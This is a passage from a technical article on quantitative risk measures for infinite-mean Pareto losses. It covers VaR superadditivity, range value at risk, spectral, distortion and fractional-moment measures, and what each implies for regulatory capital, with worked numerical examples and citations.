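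No such theorem is possible for finite-mean losses, apart from a trivial case. The average of VaR over all levels from 0 to 1 is the mean. If the means are finite, the VaR of the sum and the sum of the VaRs therefore have the same average, so neither can be larger at every level. Chen and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that the two can be equal at every level only if the losses are comonotonic, meaning that they always rise and fall together. This case is trivial because comonotonic losses never offset one another, so pooling them changes nothing.

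### Unequal and dependent losses

Real portfolios rarely contain identical, independent losses. Chen and colleagues therefore treat superadditivity as a property of the whole set of losses, including how they depend on each other. They call the property universal VaR superadditivity when the VaR of the sum is at least the sum of the VaRs at every level. A stronger, weighted version requires the inequality to hold for every choice of portfolio weights.

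Their main theorem shows that the weighted version still holds if we apply a different increasing convex function to each loss. Raising independent Pareto losses with α = 1 to different powers gives losses with different tail indices. A portfolio of independent Pareto losses with α of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 is therefore superadditive at every level.

Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, compares a portfolio of unequal, independent losses with a single loss drawn at random, using the portfolio weights as probabilities. If, for each loss X, x × P(X > x) never falls as x grows, the portfolio is more likely than the single loss to exceed any given amount. Under this condition, halving a loss never cuts its probability of exceeding a given amount by more than half. The example of the two insurers relies on the same mechanism.

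*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares portfolios diversified to different degrees. For independent infinite-mean Pareto losses with the same distribution, spreading the weights more evenly always makes the total loss larger in the sense of first-order dominance. An insurer with half its exposure in one loss and a quarter in each of two others would be better off than one with a third in each of the three. The result also holds for some positively dependent losses.

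Positive dependence matters in practice because one event often causes losses at several firms. *VaR at Its Extremes* (Mohammed, 2025) studies a model in which each loss is the larger of two amounts, one from a shock common to all the losses and one from a shock specific to that loss. The shocks have a power-law tail with α = 1. VaR is superadditive at every level in this model, however large the common shock is relative to the individual shocks. If only the common shock remains, the losses are comonotonic and VaR is exactly additive.

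Mohammed also shows that if a set of non-negative losses is superadditive at every level, and not merely additive, at least two of them have an infinite mean. A single infinite-mean line of business therefore cannot produce this effect when all the others have finite means.

### Consequences for other risk measures

Chen and colleagues show that the penalty arises under a large class of risk measures, so a regulator might not avoid it by switching to another finite measure. The class consists of law-invariant measures that are monotone (a loss with larger exceedance probabilities never receives a lower value) and comonotonic-additive (the risk of a sum of comonotonic losses equals the sum of their risks). It includes VaR and range value at risk (RVaR), which is the average of VaR between level p and a cut-off q below 1.

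The proof replaces the losses with comonotonic ones that have the same individual distributions. The sum of the separate risks is then the risk of the comonotonic total. Under universal superadditivity, the actual total is more likely than the comonotonic total to exceed any amount, so a monotone measure must give the actual total at least as high a value. For the two losses with α = 1/2, RVaR between 99% and 99.9% is 100,000 for each loss and 399,999 for their sum, so averaging the quantiles does not reduce the penalty for adding the losses together.

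If the weighted version holds and one of these measures is also positively homogeneous, an investor who uses it minimises risk by putting the whole exposure into the loss with the lowest measured risk. Chen and Wang model a market in which agents can trade infinite-mean losses. At equilibrium the agents may swap entire positions, but nobody shares a risk. If the losses have a finite mean and the agents use ES, the agents share the losses in proportion to their initial exposures.

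### Whether the penalty is real

If risk means the chance of exceeding a given amount, combining two infinite-mean Pareto losses creates risk that neither had alone. A firm with any fixed amount of capital above the minimum loss is more likely to fail if it holds half of each loss than if it holds one whole loss. Its capital requirement should therefore be higher when it holds the two halves.

A finite, law-invariant measure cannot reflect this if it is monotone, subadditive and positively homogeneous. Monotonicity implies that the half-and-half portfolio has at least the measured risk of a single loss, while subadditivity and positive homogeneity imply that it has no more. The measure therefore treats the two holdings as equally risky, although the portfolio is more likely to exceed any given loss amount. This argument does not cover ES, because ES is infinite for both holdings.

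The loans discussed earlier, each of which loses $100 with probability 0.8%, are a different case. Holding half of each of two loans doubles the chance of losing at least $50, from 0.8% to 1.6%, but cuts the chance of losing $100 from 0.8% to 0.0064%. The 99% VaR reflects only the first change, so the objection to VaR is fair there. Superadditivity at one confidence level is therefore weak evidence that diversification increases risk. The evidence is strong when the portfolio is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount, as with portfolios of infinite-mean Pareto losses.

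Mohammed proves that for losses with a finite minimum, with or without a finite mean, VaR is subadditive at all levels only if the losses are comonotonic, so subadditivity at every level is not a realistic requirement. Even for the Pareto losses with α = 1.6, which have a finite mean, VaR is superadditive at some levels. An infinite mean makes it possible for VaR to be superadditive at all levels, including the high ones that regulators use.

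A risk-averse person who maximises expected utility assigns minus infinity to both holdings. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the stochastic dominance theorem therefore does not imply that this person prefers the single loss.

### Where the effect weakens or reverses

Capping the losses restores some of the benefit of diversification. Mohammed shows that if every loss has a finite minimum and maximum and the losses are not comonotonic, VaR is superadditive at some levels and subadditive at others.

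Suppose we cap each of the two losses with α = 1/2 at 1,000,000. At the 99% level, the VaR of the sum is still 39,999, while the separate VaRs add up to 20,000. At 99.9%, each loss has a VaR equal to the cap, so the separate VaRs add up to 2,000,000. The VaR of the sum is only just over 1,000,000, because both losses are very unlikely to be near the cap in the same year. The penalty for adding the losses becomes a benefit at a level of about 99.86%, and at 99.9% the VaR of the sum is almost half below the total of the separate VaRs.

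Since wealth is finite, some such reversal must occur in reality. How much it matters depends on where the cap lies relative to the confidence level. In the standing example, with α = 0.8, a minimum of $1 million and a cap of $1 trillion, the 99% VaR of two pooled losses is still $761 million, against $632 million for the sum of the separate VaRs. The ES of the capped losses is finite and subadditive, so by that measure pooling is better. The two measures give different results because pooling makes losses of hundreds of millions more likely and losses near the cap much less likely. A supervisor who cares mostly about losses near the cap has a good reason to encourage pooling even though it raises VaR.

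Dependence between losses can also break the pattern. Mohammed constructs two infinite-mean losses for which VaR is subadditive between the 28% and 50% levels and superadditive elsewhere. He also pairs an infinite-mean loss with a bounded loss that is small whenever the first is large. VaR is then subadditive at every level from 50% up, although at 99% the VaR of the combined loss is only 0.98 below the two separate VaRs' total of 99.99.

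The tail index alone does not determine what happens at every level either. Liu and Mao show that if one loss is superadditive under all weights, another with practically the same tail may not be, because the rest of the distribution matters too. They also construct a stream of losses arriving at random times for which the dominance fails over a short period but, for any given weights, holds over every sufficiently long one. An annual capital rule and a ten-year one could therefore treat pooling differently.

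Müller (2026) proves in *Weighted universal Value-at-Risk Superadditivity for discrete distributions* that the weighted version fails for independent losses that can take only separate values, so rounding losses to whole cents is enough to break it. For two independent St. Petersburg games, for example, VaR is superadditive with equal weights but not with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Chen and colleagues calculate that the unequally weighted average has a VaR of at most 3.8 at the 55% level, while a single game has a VaR of 4.

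Müller's theorem limits the mathematical result more than the practical conclusion. Rounding each loss to the nearest cent changes the VaR of a weighted average by at most half a cent, so it cannot remove a penalty of many millions of dollars. Rounding can reverse the inequality only where the two sides were already almost equal.

### Capital set firm by firm

Supervisors usually set capital for each firm separately. If VaR is subadditive across firms, the separate requirements add up to at least the VaR of the combined loss, so their sum is conservative. For two firms whose independent Pareto losses each have α = 1.6 and a minimum of $1 million, the separate 99% VaRs total $35.6 million, and the 99% VaR of the combined loss is $29.9 million.

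With α = 0.8, the error is in the opposite direction. In the table, each firm faces an independent loss with a minimum of $1 million and holds its own VaR at 99%. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Number of firms | Total of the firms' VaRs | 99% VaR of the combined loss | Chance that the combined loss exceeds the firms' total | Level at which the firms' VaRs would cover the combined VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
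| 1 | 316 | 316 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 632 | 761 | 1.2% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 3,162 | 5,766 | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 31,623 | 103,100 | 2.7% | 99.6% |

Each of the hundred firms meets a one-in-a-hundred-years standard, but their combined loss exceeds their combined capital about once in 37 years. They would need more than three times as much capital to meet the same standard as a system. Because the separate requirements add up to less than the combined one, a firm has a reason to divide a loss among several entities.

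A supervisor can close the gap by raising the level for each firm, but the right level depends on α and the number of firms. With α = 0.6, a hundred firms would need a level of about 99.8%. Estimating the VaR of the combined loss directly and then dividing it among the firms is probably better, but this requires a model of how their losses depend on each other.

The comparison treats the firms' capital as a common fund, but one firm's spare capital does not normally pay for another's losses, so even the right total may not be enough. If ten independent firms each hold capital at the 99% level, the chance that at least one runs out in a given year is 9.6%.

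The figures also depend on the firms' losses being independent. If the losses were perfectly dependent, so that they all rose and fell together, the combined VaR would equal the sum of the firms' VaRs, and the shortfall would disappear. For finite-mean losses, supervisors can often treat perfect dependence as a cautious assumption. But Chen and Wang cite a 2004 study by Alink and colleagues which found that, for one family of positively dependent infinite-mean losses, stronger dependence makes very large totals less likely. A supervisor who adds up the firms' VaRs because they believe perfect dependence is the worst case could therefore require too little capital.

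## Range value at risk

Range value at risk (RVaR) is an average of quantiles, like ES, but the average stops at an outer cut-off q below 1. For a loss X and levels p and q, with p below q,

RVaR_p,q(X) = 1/(q − p) × ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from p to q.

If the loss has a continuous distribution, RVaR is its expected value given that it falls between its p-quantile and its q-quantile. This average lies between VaR at p and VaR at q, which are both finite when p and q are strictly between 0 and 1. RVaR at such levels is therefore finite for every loss distribution. Fissler and Ziegel (2020), in *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts*, count this as an important advantage over ES.

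### Two limits and several notations

As q falls towards p, the range narrows to a single level and RVaR tends to VaR at p, provided the quantile does not jump there. This condition holds for every Pareto loss. As q rises towards 1, RVaR tends to ES at p. If the mean is infinite, RVaR is finite for each q below 1 but grows without limit as q approaches 1.

When ES is finite, RVaR also equals ((1 − p) ES_p − (1 − q) ES_q)/(q − p). Fissler and Ziegel point out that this identity fails when ES is infinite, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. For an infinite-mean loss, the analyst has to average the quantiles directly.

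Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, proposed the measure, though not the name, as a modification of ES that is less sensitive to extreme observations. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, later worked out how it behaves when firms add losses together or divide them up. Bairakdar, Cao and Mailhot (2020), in *Range Value-at-Risk*, applied it to extreme value models. The three papers label the same range differently:

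| Paper | The two numbers it uses | For p = 95% and q = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Cont and colleagues | 1 − q and 1 − p | 0.001 and 0.05 |
| Embrechts and colleagues | 1 − q and the width q − p | 0.001 and 0.049 |
| Bairakdar and colleagues | p and q | 0.95 and 0.999 |

Cont and colleagues also count profits as positive, so their range lies in the left tail and they reverse the sign of the quantiles.

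### Values for a Pareto loss

For a Pareto loss with minimum 1, RVaR is the integral of (1 − u)^(−1/α) from p to q, divided by q − p. When α is not 1, this gives

RVaR_p,q = α/(1 − α) × [(1 − q)^(1 − 1/α) − (1 − p)^(1 − 1/α)] / (q − p).

In the standing example, with α = 0.8 and a minimum of $1 million, the factor in front is 4 and the exponent is −0.25. For p = 95% and q = 99.9%, the two terms in the brackets are 5.62 and 2.11, so RVaR is 4 × 3.51/0.049, or $286 million. These terms equal (1 − q) VaR_q and (1 − p) VaR_p, so anyone who knows α and the two VaRs can calculate RVaR. Bairakdar and colleagues derive a similar formula for any loss with a generalised Pareto tail. Both formulas divide by zero at α = 1, where RVaR is instead the logarithm of (1 − p)/(1 − q), divided by q − p.

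The table shows RVaR from p = 95% for the two Pareto losses, in millions of dollars.

| Outer cut-off q | α = 1.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 13.6 | 286 |
| 99.99% | 15.7 | 632 |
| 99.999% | 16.6 | 1,254 |
| 99.9999% | 17.0 | 2,361 |
| Limit as q rises to 1 (ES) | 17.3 | infinite |

With α = 1.6, RVaR hardly changes as q rises above 99.99%. With α = 0.8, each nine added to q multiplies the first term in the brackets by 10^(1/α − 1), or 1.78, while the second term stays the same and the width of the range barely changes. RVaR therefore grows by factors of 2.21, 1.98 and 1.88 in the table, approaching 1.78. With α = 0.6, the factor would approach 4.64. At α = 1, each added nine increases RVaR by about $46 million.

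Most of the average comes from the levels just below q. With p at 95% and q at 99.999%, the levels above 99.9% make up 2% of the range but contribute 78% of the RVaR. Raising the inner level p also increases RVaR, because these large quantiles are then averaged over a narrower range. With q still at 99.999%, RVaR rises from $1,254 million to $5,854 million when p goes from 95% to 99%.

The choice of q can affect RVaR about as much as uncertainty about α. If an analyst is unsure whether α is 0.7 or 0.9, RVaR between 95% and 99.9% could be anywhere from $139 million to $747 million, a factor of 5.4. With α fixed at 0.8, raising q from 99.9% to 99.999% multiplies RVaR by 4.4. More data would reduce the uncertainty about α, but the supervisor would still have to choose q.

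### The axioms it keeps and loses

RVaR is monotone, cash-additive, positively homogeneous and comonotonic-additive. VaR has these four properties at every level, and averaging preserves them.

RVaR is not subadditive. Cont and colleagues recall that a weighted average of quantiles is subadditive only if the weights never fall as losses get worse, and the weights in RVaR drop to zero at q. In the earlier example of two independent loans that each lose $100 with probability 0.8%, the RVaR between 98% and 99% is zero for each loan but $59 for the pair. Since RVaR is positively homogeneous, it cannot be convex either. Embrechts and colleagues note that ES is the only convex member of the family that runs from VaR through RVaR to ES.

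They also prove a weaker form of subadditivity. The RVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the separate RVaRs if the tail probability left out for the sum equals the total left out for the separate losses, and the range for the sum is as wide as the widest separate range. For the two independent Pareto losses with α = 1/2 discussed earlier, the separate RVaRs between 99% and 99.9% total 200,000, about half the RVaR of the sum over the same range. Between 98.9% and 99.8%, which meets both conditions, the RVaR of the sum is only 181,817.

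Embrechts and colleagues state this theorem for losses with finite means, but it extends to non-negative losses with infinite means, because capping each loss at an amount far above all the quantiles in the calculation makes every mean finite and leaves every RVaR unchanged. But the guarantee weakens as the number of losses grows. With fifty losses and a q of 99.9% for each, it applies only to an RVaR of the sum that leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes.

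The theorem is also useful when the dependence between the losses is unknown. Whatever the dependence between two losses from the standing example, the theorem implies that the RVaR of their sum between 95% and 99.9% is at most twice the RVaR of one loss between 95.05% and 99.95%. This bound is $746 million, while the separate RVaRs between 95% and 99.9% add up to $573 million. In *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem*, Liu, Liu and Teng (2025) use a new RVaR inequality to derive further bounds for unknown dependence.

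*Extreme-case Range Value-at-Risk under Increasing Failure Rate* (2025) describes earlier work on another worst-case problem, finding the largest possible RVaR when an analyst knows only the mean and variance of a loss and perhaps the general shape of its distribution. These bounds do not apply to infinite-mean losses because they require a finite mean and variance. Bairakdar and colleagues extend RVaR to several losses at once, partly because ES can be infinite. For two losses, their measure is a curve of pairs of amounts, so a supervisor would still need a rule for turning it into a capital requirement.

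Because RVaR leaves out part of the tail, a firm can lower its total capital requirement by dividing a loss among subsidiaries, without reducing the loss. Suppose a firm with the loss in the standing example sets up ten subsidiaries, and each must hold capital equal to its RVaR between 95% and 99.9%. Nine of them divide up the worst 0.9% of cases, each agreeing to pay the whole loss in a different 0.1% of all cases, and the tenth pays in the rest. The first nine each have an RVaR of zero, so the total requirement is the tenth's RVaR of $93 million, compared with $286 million for the undivided loss. By the theorem of Embrechts and colleagues, no other division among ten subsidiaries gives a lower total.

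In a talk on this work, *Quantile-based Risk Sharing and Equilibria*, Embrechts (2017) gave the bank UBS as a possible real example. UBS's risk systems treated AAA-rated securities backed by pools of debt as almost riskless, and the bank increased its holdings of them more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007. An investor can get a similar result without subsidiaries. Mi, Pan and Xu (2026) find in *Dynamic Portfolio Selection under Range Value-at-Risk with Logarithmic Returns* that a portfolio chosen only to minimise RVaR may leave its owner with nothing in the worst states.

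### Trimmed means, capped losses and conditional averages

Three other calculations also limit the influence of the largest losses, and it is easy to confuse them with RVaR.

A trimmed mean is the average of a data set after the analyst drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest observations. It estimates an RVaR whose range is symmetric, such as 5% to 95%. For capital purposes, the range lies in the right tail. With 10,000 recorded losses, an estimate of RVaR between 95% and 99.9% drops the largest 10 and averages the next 490. The number dropped has to grow with the sample, because if the mean is infinite and the analyst always drops only the largest loss as an outlier, the average of the rest still grows without limit as the sample grows.

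Another calculation caps the loss at a fixed amount and takes the ES of the result, so it counts the worst cases at the cap, whereas RVaR leaves them out. If we cap the loss in the standing example at its 99.9% VaR, its ES at 95% is $393 million, while RVaR between 95% and 99.9% is $286 million. Because the cap is an amount of money rather than a probability like q, it does not scale with the loss. If every loss doubles, RVaR doubles to $573 million, but the ES with the same cap rises only to $641 million. The capped calculation is therefore not positively homogeneous, but it is subadditive for non-negative losses, because capping a total never gives more than capping each loss and then adding.

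The last calculation discards all outcomes above a threshold and takes the ES of the remaining distribution, called the conditional ES here. If the threshold is VaR at q, the result is an RVaR with a slightly wider range, from p × q to q. In the running example it is $282 million instead of $286 million. The difference becomes serious when the threshold is a fixed amount. Suppose the threshold is $100 million and a firm loses $90 million with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. The conditional ES at 95% is $90 million. If the possible loss grows to $110 million, the calculation discards it and the conditional ES drops to zero. RVaR between 95% and 99.9% rises from $90 million to $110 million, as a monotone measure should.

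### Grounds for choosing the outer cut-off

Bairakdar and colleagues suggest high values of both p and q for infinite-mean losses. A supervisor needs a more specific criterion, because 99.9% and 99.999% are both high, yet the requirements based on them in the running example differ by a factor of more than four.

One possibility is to set q at the highest level the data can inform. A sample of n independent yearly losses contains almost no information about levels above 1 − 1/n. Cont and colleagues remark that if q is above this level, the estimate of RVaR is indistinguishable from the sample ES, although the largest loss in fact enters the average with a reduced weight. Setting q from the data avoids this, but if each firm uses its own records, firms with less data hold less capital for the same risk. In the standing example, a firm with 100 years of losses would set q at 99% and hold $105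 million, while one with 1,000 years would set q at 99.9% and hold $286 million. The supervisor could avoid the difference by setting one q for the whole industry, but it would still have to raise q as records lengthened, and capital would rise each time.

The supervisor could instead set q by deciding which events are too rare to matter for policy. For yearly losses, a q of 99.9% leaves out those that occur less than once in a thousand years. This choice is open to public debate and treats all firms alike, which probably makes it the best basis for a general rule. However, it is easy to misread q as the probability that capital equal to the RVaR will cover a year's loss. In the standing example, the loss exceeds the RVaR of $286 million about once in 92 years. Even with q at 99.999%, the loss exceeds the resulting higher RVaR about once in 300 years. If the aim is for firms to survive all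 but one year in a thousand, the right measure is VaR at 99.9%, which is $5,623 million.

The cut-off could also reflect the most that anyone can pay. If the firm, its insurers and the state together can cover $100 billion, the loss in the standing example exceeds that amount with probability 0.01%, so q is 99.99% and RVaR is $632 million. If they can cover only $10 billion, q is 99.94% and RVaR is $340 million. The supervisor would have to calculate q once, from a reference distribution, and keep it fixed. If firms recalculated q whenever their own losses changed, worse losses would be more likely to exceed the limit, which would lower q and could reduce the requirement, as in the example with the $100 million threshold.

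If the payers would pay up to the cap in the worst cases, the ES of the capped loss describes their position better than RVaR does. With a cap of $100 billion, the ES at 95% is $831 million, of which $200 million comes from the cases that RVaR leaves out. Reinsurance contracts often have such a cap, as Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) note in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*. They also show that if the cap applies to the combined payment, pooling independent infinite-mean Pareto losses still makes the payment more likely to exceed any given amount between the minimum loss and the cap. A supervisor who uses the capped measure therefore gets a finite requirement with a clear meaning, but should not expect it to fall when a payer replaces one whole loss with equal shares of several.

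## Spectral, distortion and fractional-moment measures

RVaR stays finite because it gives no weight to levels above q. To avoid this abrupt cut-off, a supervisor could keep some weight on every level but reduce it towards the extreme, or could take a root of each loss before averaging. Both methods can give finite values for infinite-mean losses, but neither produces a coherent measure, and the values depend heavily on a parameter the supervisor must choose.

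### Spectral measures

ES gives equal weight to every level above p. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, looked for other weightings that also produce coherent measures. His spectral measures are weighted averages of VaR over all levels:

M_φ(X) = ∫ φ(u) VaR_u(X) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weights φ(u) must be non-negative, integrate to 1 and never fall as u rises. Acerbi's summary is that a measure is coherent "if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". For ES, φ is zero below p and 1/(1 − p) above it.

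*Extreme Spectral Risk Measures* (2011), which applies these measures to the margins that futures clearinghouses demand, uses weights that rise exponentially:

φ(u) = R e^(−R(1−u)) / (1 − e^(−R)),

where R > 0 expresses the user's aversion to risk. With R = 100, the Pareto loss with α = 1.6 and a minimum of $1 million has a value of $42.2 million, not far from its 99% ES of $47.4 million. With α = 0.8 the value is infinite, whatever R is.

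The same happens with every spectral measure and every non-negative infinite-mean loss, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Because φ never falls and integrates to 1, it has some positive value c at a level v below 1, and it is at least c at every level from v to 1.
2. M_φ(X) is therefore at least c times the integral of VaR from v to 1, which is c(1 − v) ES_v(X), and this is infinite.

RVaR is a finite weighted average of quantiles, but it is not a spectral measure, so its finiteness does not imply that spectral measures are finite for infinite-mean losses. Acerbi remarked that in real-world risk management the integral "will always be well defined and finite". His sufficient condition, bounded weights and finite means, is correct, but the catastrophe and operational losses described earlier may not meet it. *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk* also allows a point mass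 on the worst possible outcome, which makes the measure infinite for any unbounded loss, even one with a finite mean.

A weighted average that is finite for an infinite-mean loss must therefore have weights that decrease somewhere as the quantile level rises, so, like RVaR, it is not subadditive. Acerbi's proof uses two equally likely events and two losses, one larger in the first event and the other larger in the second. Suppose a measure spreads a weight of 0.6 over the levels from 98% to 99% and 0.4 over those from 99% to 100%, and that each event has a probability of 1%. One loss is $10 million in the first event and $40 million in the second. The other is $20 million in the first and $10 million in the second. Otherwise both are zero. The measure is $22 million for one loss and $14 million for the other, a total of $36 million, but for their sum it is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50, or $38 million.

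The weights must fall faster for a heavier tail if the average is to be finite. If they are proportional to (1 − u)^b near u = 1, the average is finite for a Pareto loss exactly when b is above 1/α − 1. This threshold is 0.25 for α = 0.8 and 0.67 for α = 0.6. Cont and colleagues note that a weighted average is finite for every distribution if the weights are zero near both ends, as they are for VaR and RVaR.

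### Distortion measures and the proportional-hazard transform

Distortion measures are a wider class that includes both the spectral measures and the finite ones. For a non-negative loss, the analyst applies an increasing function g to each exceedance probability and then integrates:

ρ_g(X) = ∫ g(P(X > x)) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity,

where g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If g leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is the mean. For VaR at level p, g jumps from 0 to 1 at the probability 1 − p. For ES, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the probability goes from 0 to 1 − p, and for RVaR the line starts at 1 − q instead of 0. The weight on VaR at level u is the slope of g at 1 − u. Weights that never fall as losses get worse therefore correspond to a concave g, one whose slope never increases.

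All distortion measures are monotone, cash-additive, positively homogeneous and comonotonic-additive. Chen and Wang say that many of the useful measures for infinite-mean losses are distortion measures, but only those with a non-concave g are useful for such losses.

The actuarial literature started with concave functions because of how insurers price cover. In *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, Shaun Wang (1996), who is not the Wang cited earlier, looked for a rule for setting insurance premiums. Insurers often divide cover into layers, each of which pays only the part of a loss between two amounts. Premiums for higher layers are usually a larger multiple of the expected payment, and a concave g reproduces this pattern.

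His preferred example was the proportional-hazard transform, g(s) = s^r with r of at most 1. For a Pareto loss with minimum 1 and tail index α, the transformed exceedance probability is x^(−αr), so the transformed loss is also Pareto, with tail index αr. Its mean is

αr/(αr − 1) if αr is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

An r below 1 makes the tail heavier. In a second paper, *Implementation of Proportional Hazards Transforms in Ratemaking*, Wang recommended lower values of r when the loss distribution is less certain, from 0.96 or more for slight ambiguity down to between 0.5 and 0.8 for extreme ambiguity. He also warned that the premium can be infinite. In one of his examples, claims have a tail index of 1.1 and r is 0.9, so the transformed index is 0.99 and the premium is finite only because each policy has a limit.

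A supervisor would have to choose r above 1/α, and so above 1, to get a finite value for an infinite-mean loss. In the standing example, with α = 0.8 and a minimum of $1 million, r must be above 1.25. With r = 1.5, the value is $1 million × 1.2/0.2, or $6 million. The loss exceeds this amount in almost one year in four.

The value is so low because an r above 1 shrinks small probabilities, and the rarer the event, the more the transform understates its probability. With r = 1.5, 1% becomes 0.1%, and one in a million becomes one in a billion. With r = 2, the measure is the expected value of the smaller of two independent draws from the loss distribution, which is a strange basis for a capital requirement.

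The fault is clearer for losses with a finite mean. The Pareto loss with α = 1.6 has a mean of $2.67 million, but its transformed value with r = 1.5 is $1.71 million, so capital set at that value would not cover even the expected loss. In his second paper, Wang considers a warranty that pays $100 with probability 0.1%. Under his transform, the premium is 1.23 times the expected cost when r is 0.97 and 2.45 times when r is 0.87. With an r of 1.5, the premium would be 3% of the expected cost.

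A supervisor could avoid very low values by applying the transform only to losses beyond a high VaR. *Improved estimators of extreme Wang distortion risk measures for very heavy-tailed distributions* (El Methni and Stupfler, 2018) uses this construction with r = 1/2. For a Pareto loss, the construction multiplies VaR by αr/(αr − 1). With r = 1.5 in the standing example, the factor is 6 and the requirement at the 99% level is $1,897 million. The loss exceeds that amount about once in 420 years.

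That looks more reasonable, but it is very sensitive to α. The figure is $643 million for α = 0.9 and $15,113 million for α = 0.7, and it is infinite when α is two thirds or less. A supervisor who raised r to keep the figure finite for a heavier tail would understate rare events even more. Wang advised lowering r when the distribution is uncertain.

### Moments of order below α

Taking a root of each loss before averaging also reduces the influence of the largest losses. For a Pareto loss X with minimum 1 and tail index α, the mean of X^a is α/(α − a) if a is below α, and infinite otherwise. For example, if α = 0.8, the loss has an infinite mean but its square root has a finite one.

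The conditional tail moment of order a is the mean of X^a among losses beyond VaR at level p. El Methni and Stupfler confirm that it exists when a is below α. For a Pareto loss it equals VaR_p^a × α/(α − a). In the standing example at the 99% level, the moment of order 1/2 is 47.4, measured in square roots of millions of dollars. That is not an amount of money, so a capital rule would have to use the power mean, which undoes the root after averaging:

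(E[X^a | X > VaR_p])^(1/a) = VaR_p × (α/(α − a))^(1/a).

Squaring 47.4 gives $2,249 million. Unlike RVaR, this figure includes the whole tail, and about 42% of the underlying moment comes from losses beyond the 99.9% VaR. But the supervisor has to choose a instead of q, and the choice of a matters about as much as the choice of q. The table shows the power mean at the 99% level in millions of dollars, with VaR for comparison.

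| Measure at 99% | α = 0.7 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 720 | 316 | 167 |
| Power mean, a = 0.25 | 4,214 | 1,415 | 613 |
| Power mean, a = 0.5 | 8,816 | 2,249 | 844 |
| Power mean, a = 0.7 | infinite | 6,168 | 1,430 |

For non-negative losses, the power mean is monotone and positively homogeneous, but when a is below 1, it is neither cash-additive nor subadditive. Adding a constant $100 million to the loss in the standing example raises the power mean of order 1/2 from $2,249 million to $2,409 million. This increase of $160 million violates cash-additivity, which requires an increase of exactly $100 million. It also violates subadditivity, because the power mean of the constant alone is $100 million, so the power mean of the total exceeds the sum of the separate power means.

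The measure is not cash-additive, so its value cannot be interpreted in the usual way, as the amount of cash that brings the measured risk to zero. A supervisor cannot check whether $2,249 million is enough in this sense, because subtracting it from the loss makes some outcomes negative, and negative numbers have no real square root.

Oddly, the root also makes the measure lower for a gamble than for a certain loss equal to the gamble's average. Suppose that, in the worst 1% of cases, a firm loses either $1 billion or $9 billion with equal probability. The power mean of order 1/2 is $4 billion, but it would be $5 billion if the firm were certain to lose $5 billion in those cases. This may suit agents with limited liability, for whom Chen and Wang say expected utility can remain useful when losses have an infinite mean, but it does not suit a supervisor acting for the public.

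Lp-quantiles keep cash-additivity. The p in their name is an exponent, written k here because p already denotes the confidence level. VaR at level p is the amount m that minimises an expected penalty, in which each dollar by which the loss exceeds m counts p and each dollar by which it falls short counts 1 − p. An Lp-quantile raises these excesses and shortfalls to the power k first. For k above 1, the best m satisfies

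p × E[(X − m)₊^(k−1)] = (1 − p) × E[(m − X)₊^(k−1)],

where the subscript + means that negative amounts count as zero. VaR corresponds to k = 1. The case k = 2 is the expectile, which is coherent for p of at least 1/2 but needs a finite mean.

The equation involves only moments of order k − 1, so for a Pareto loss it has a finite solution whenever k is below 1 + α. With k = 1.5 and p = 99%, the solution in the standing example is $886 million. The measure is monotone and positively homogeneous, and adding a fixed sum to the loss raises m by the same sum. It therefore cannot also be subadditive, by the general impossibility result for law-invariant coherent measures. Its level is also harder to explain than VaR's, since the loss exceeds this "99%" figure with probability 0.44%.

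*Beyond tail median and conditional tail expectation* applies the same idea to the losses beyond VaR, with equal weights on excesses and shortfalls. Its tail Lp-medians run from the median of those losses at k = 1 to their mean at k = 2. Between these values, they depend on both the frequency and the size of extreme losses. In the standing example, the tail Lp-median at k = 1.5 is $1,780 million, while the median is $752 million and the mean is infinite. For a supervisor who wants a finite measure that responds to the whole tail, a tail Lp-median seems better than the power mean because it is still an amount of cash in the usual sense.

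### Two proposals from extreme value statistics

Gardes (2025), in *On tail-risk measures for non-integrable heavy-tailed random variables*, proposes a new measure that exists for every heavy-tailed distribution. When the tail is not too heavy, the measure is tail-equivalent to a coherent distortion measure, meaning roughly that the two agree far out in the tail. Gardes notes that the usual estimator of ES deteriorates badly as α falls towards 1, and tests the new measure on fire insurance claims. A supervisor using the new measure would not have to switch to another when an estimate of α crossed 1. But because it is finite for infinite-mean losses, it cannot be both law-invariant and coherent.

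Despite the phrase "very heavy-tailed" in their title, El Methni and Stupfler address the different problem of improving estimates of finite measures for losses with infinite variance. They either drop the largest observations or replace them with a smaller one from the same sample, then multiply the result by a correction based on the estimated tail index. Without the correction, dropping observations from an ES calculation estimates an RVaR, and replacing them estimates the ES of a capped loss.

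The correction can be large. For a Pareto loss with α = 2, they calculate that dropping the ten largest of 1,000 losses makes an estimate of ES at 90% about 24% too low. By the same formula, the estimate is 79% too low at α = 1.1, so the correction has to multiply it by almost five. At α = 1 the required multiple is infinite. The method therefore cannot give a finite ES for an infinite-mean loss, and an analyst who leaves out the correction is estimating a different measure.

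In simulations with α between 1.33 and 2, the corrected estimators of ES performed about as well overall as the standard one. They did much better in samples with an exceptionally large maximum, more than halving the bias for one of the distributions tested. El Methni and Stupfler also studied 1,098 French commercial fire losses from 1995 and 1996 and estimated α at about 1.43. The standard estimate of the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases was €225 million, and their preferred corrected estimate was €209 million. Some coherent measures can be infinite even when the loss has a finite mean. El Methni and Stupfler could not estimate the proportional-hazard measure with r = 1/2 for this reason, because the transformed tail index would be about 0.72, which is below 1.

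### Ranking losses without measuring them

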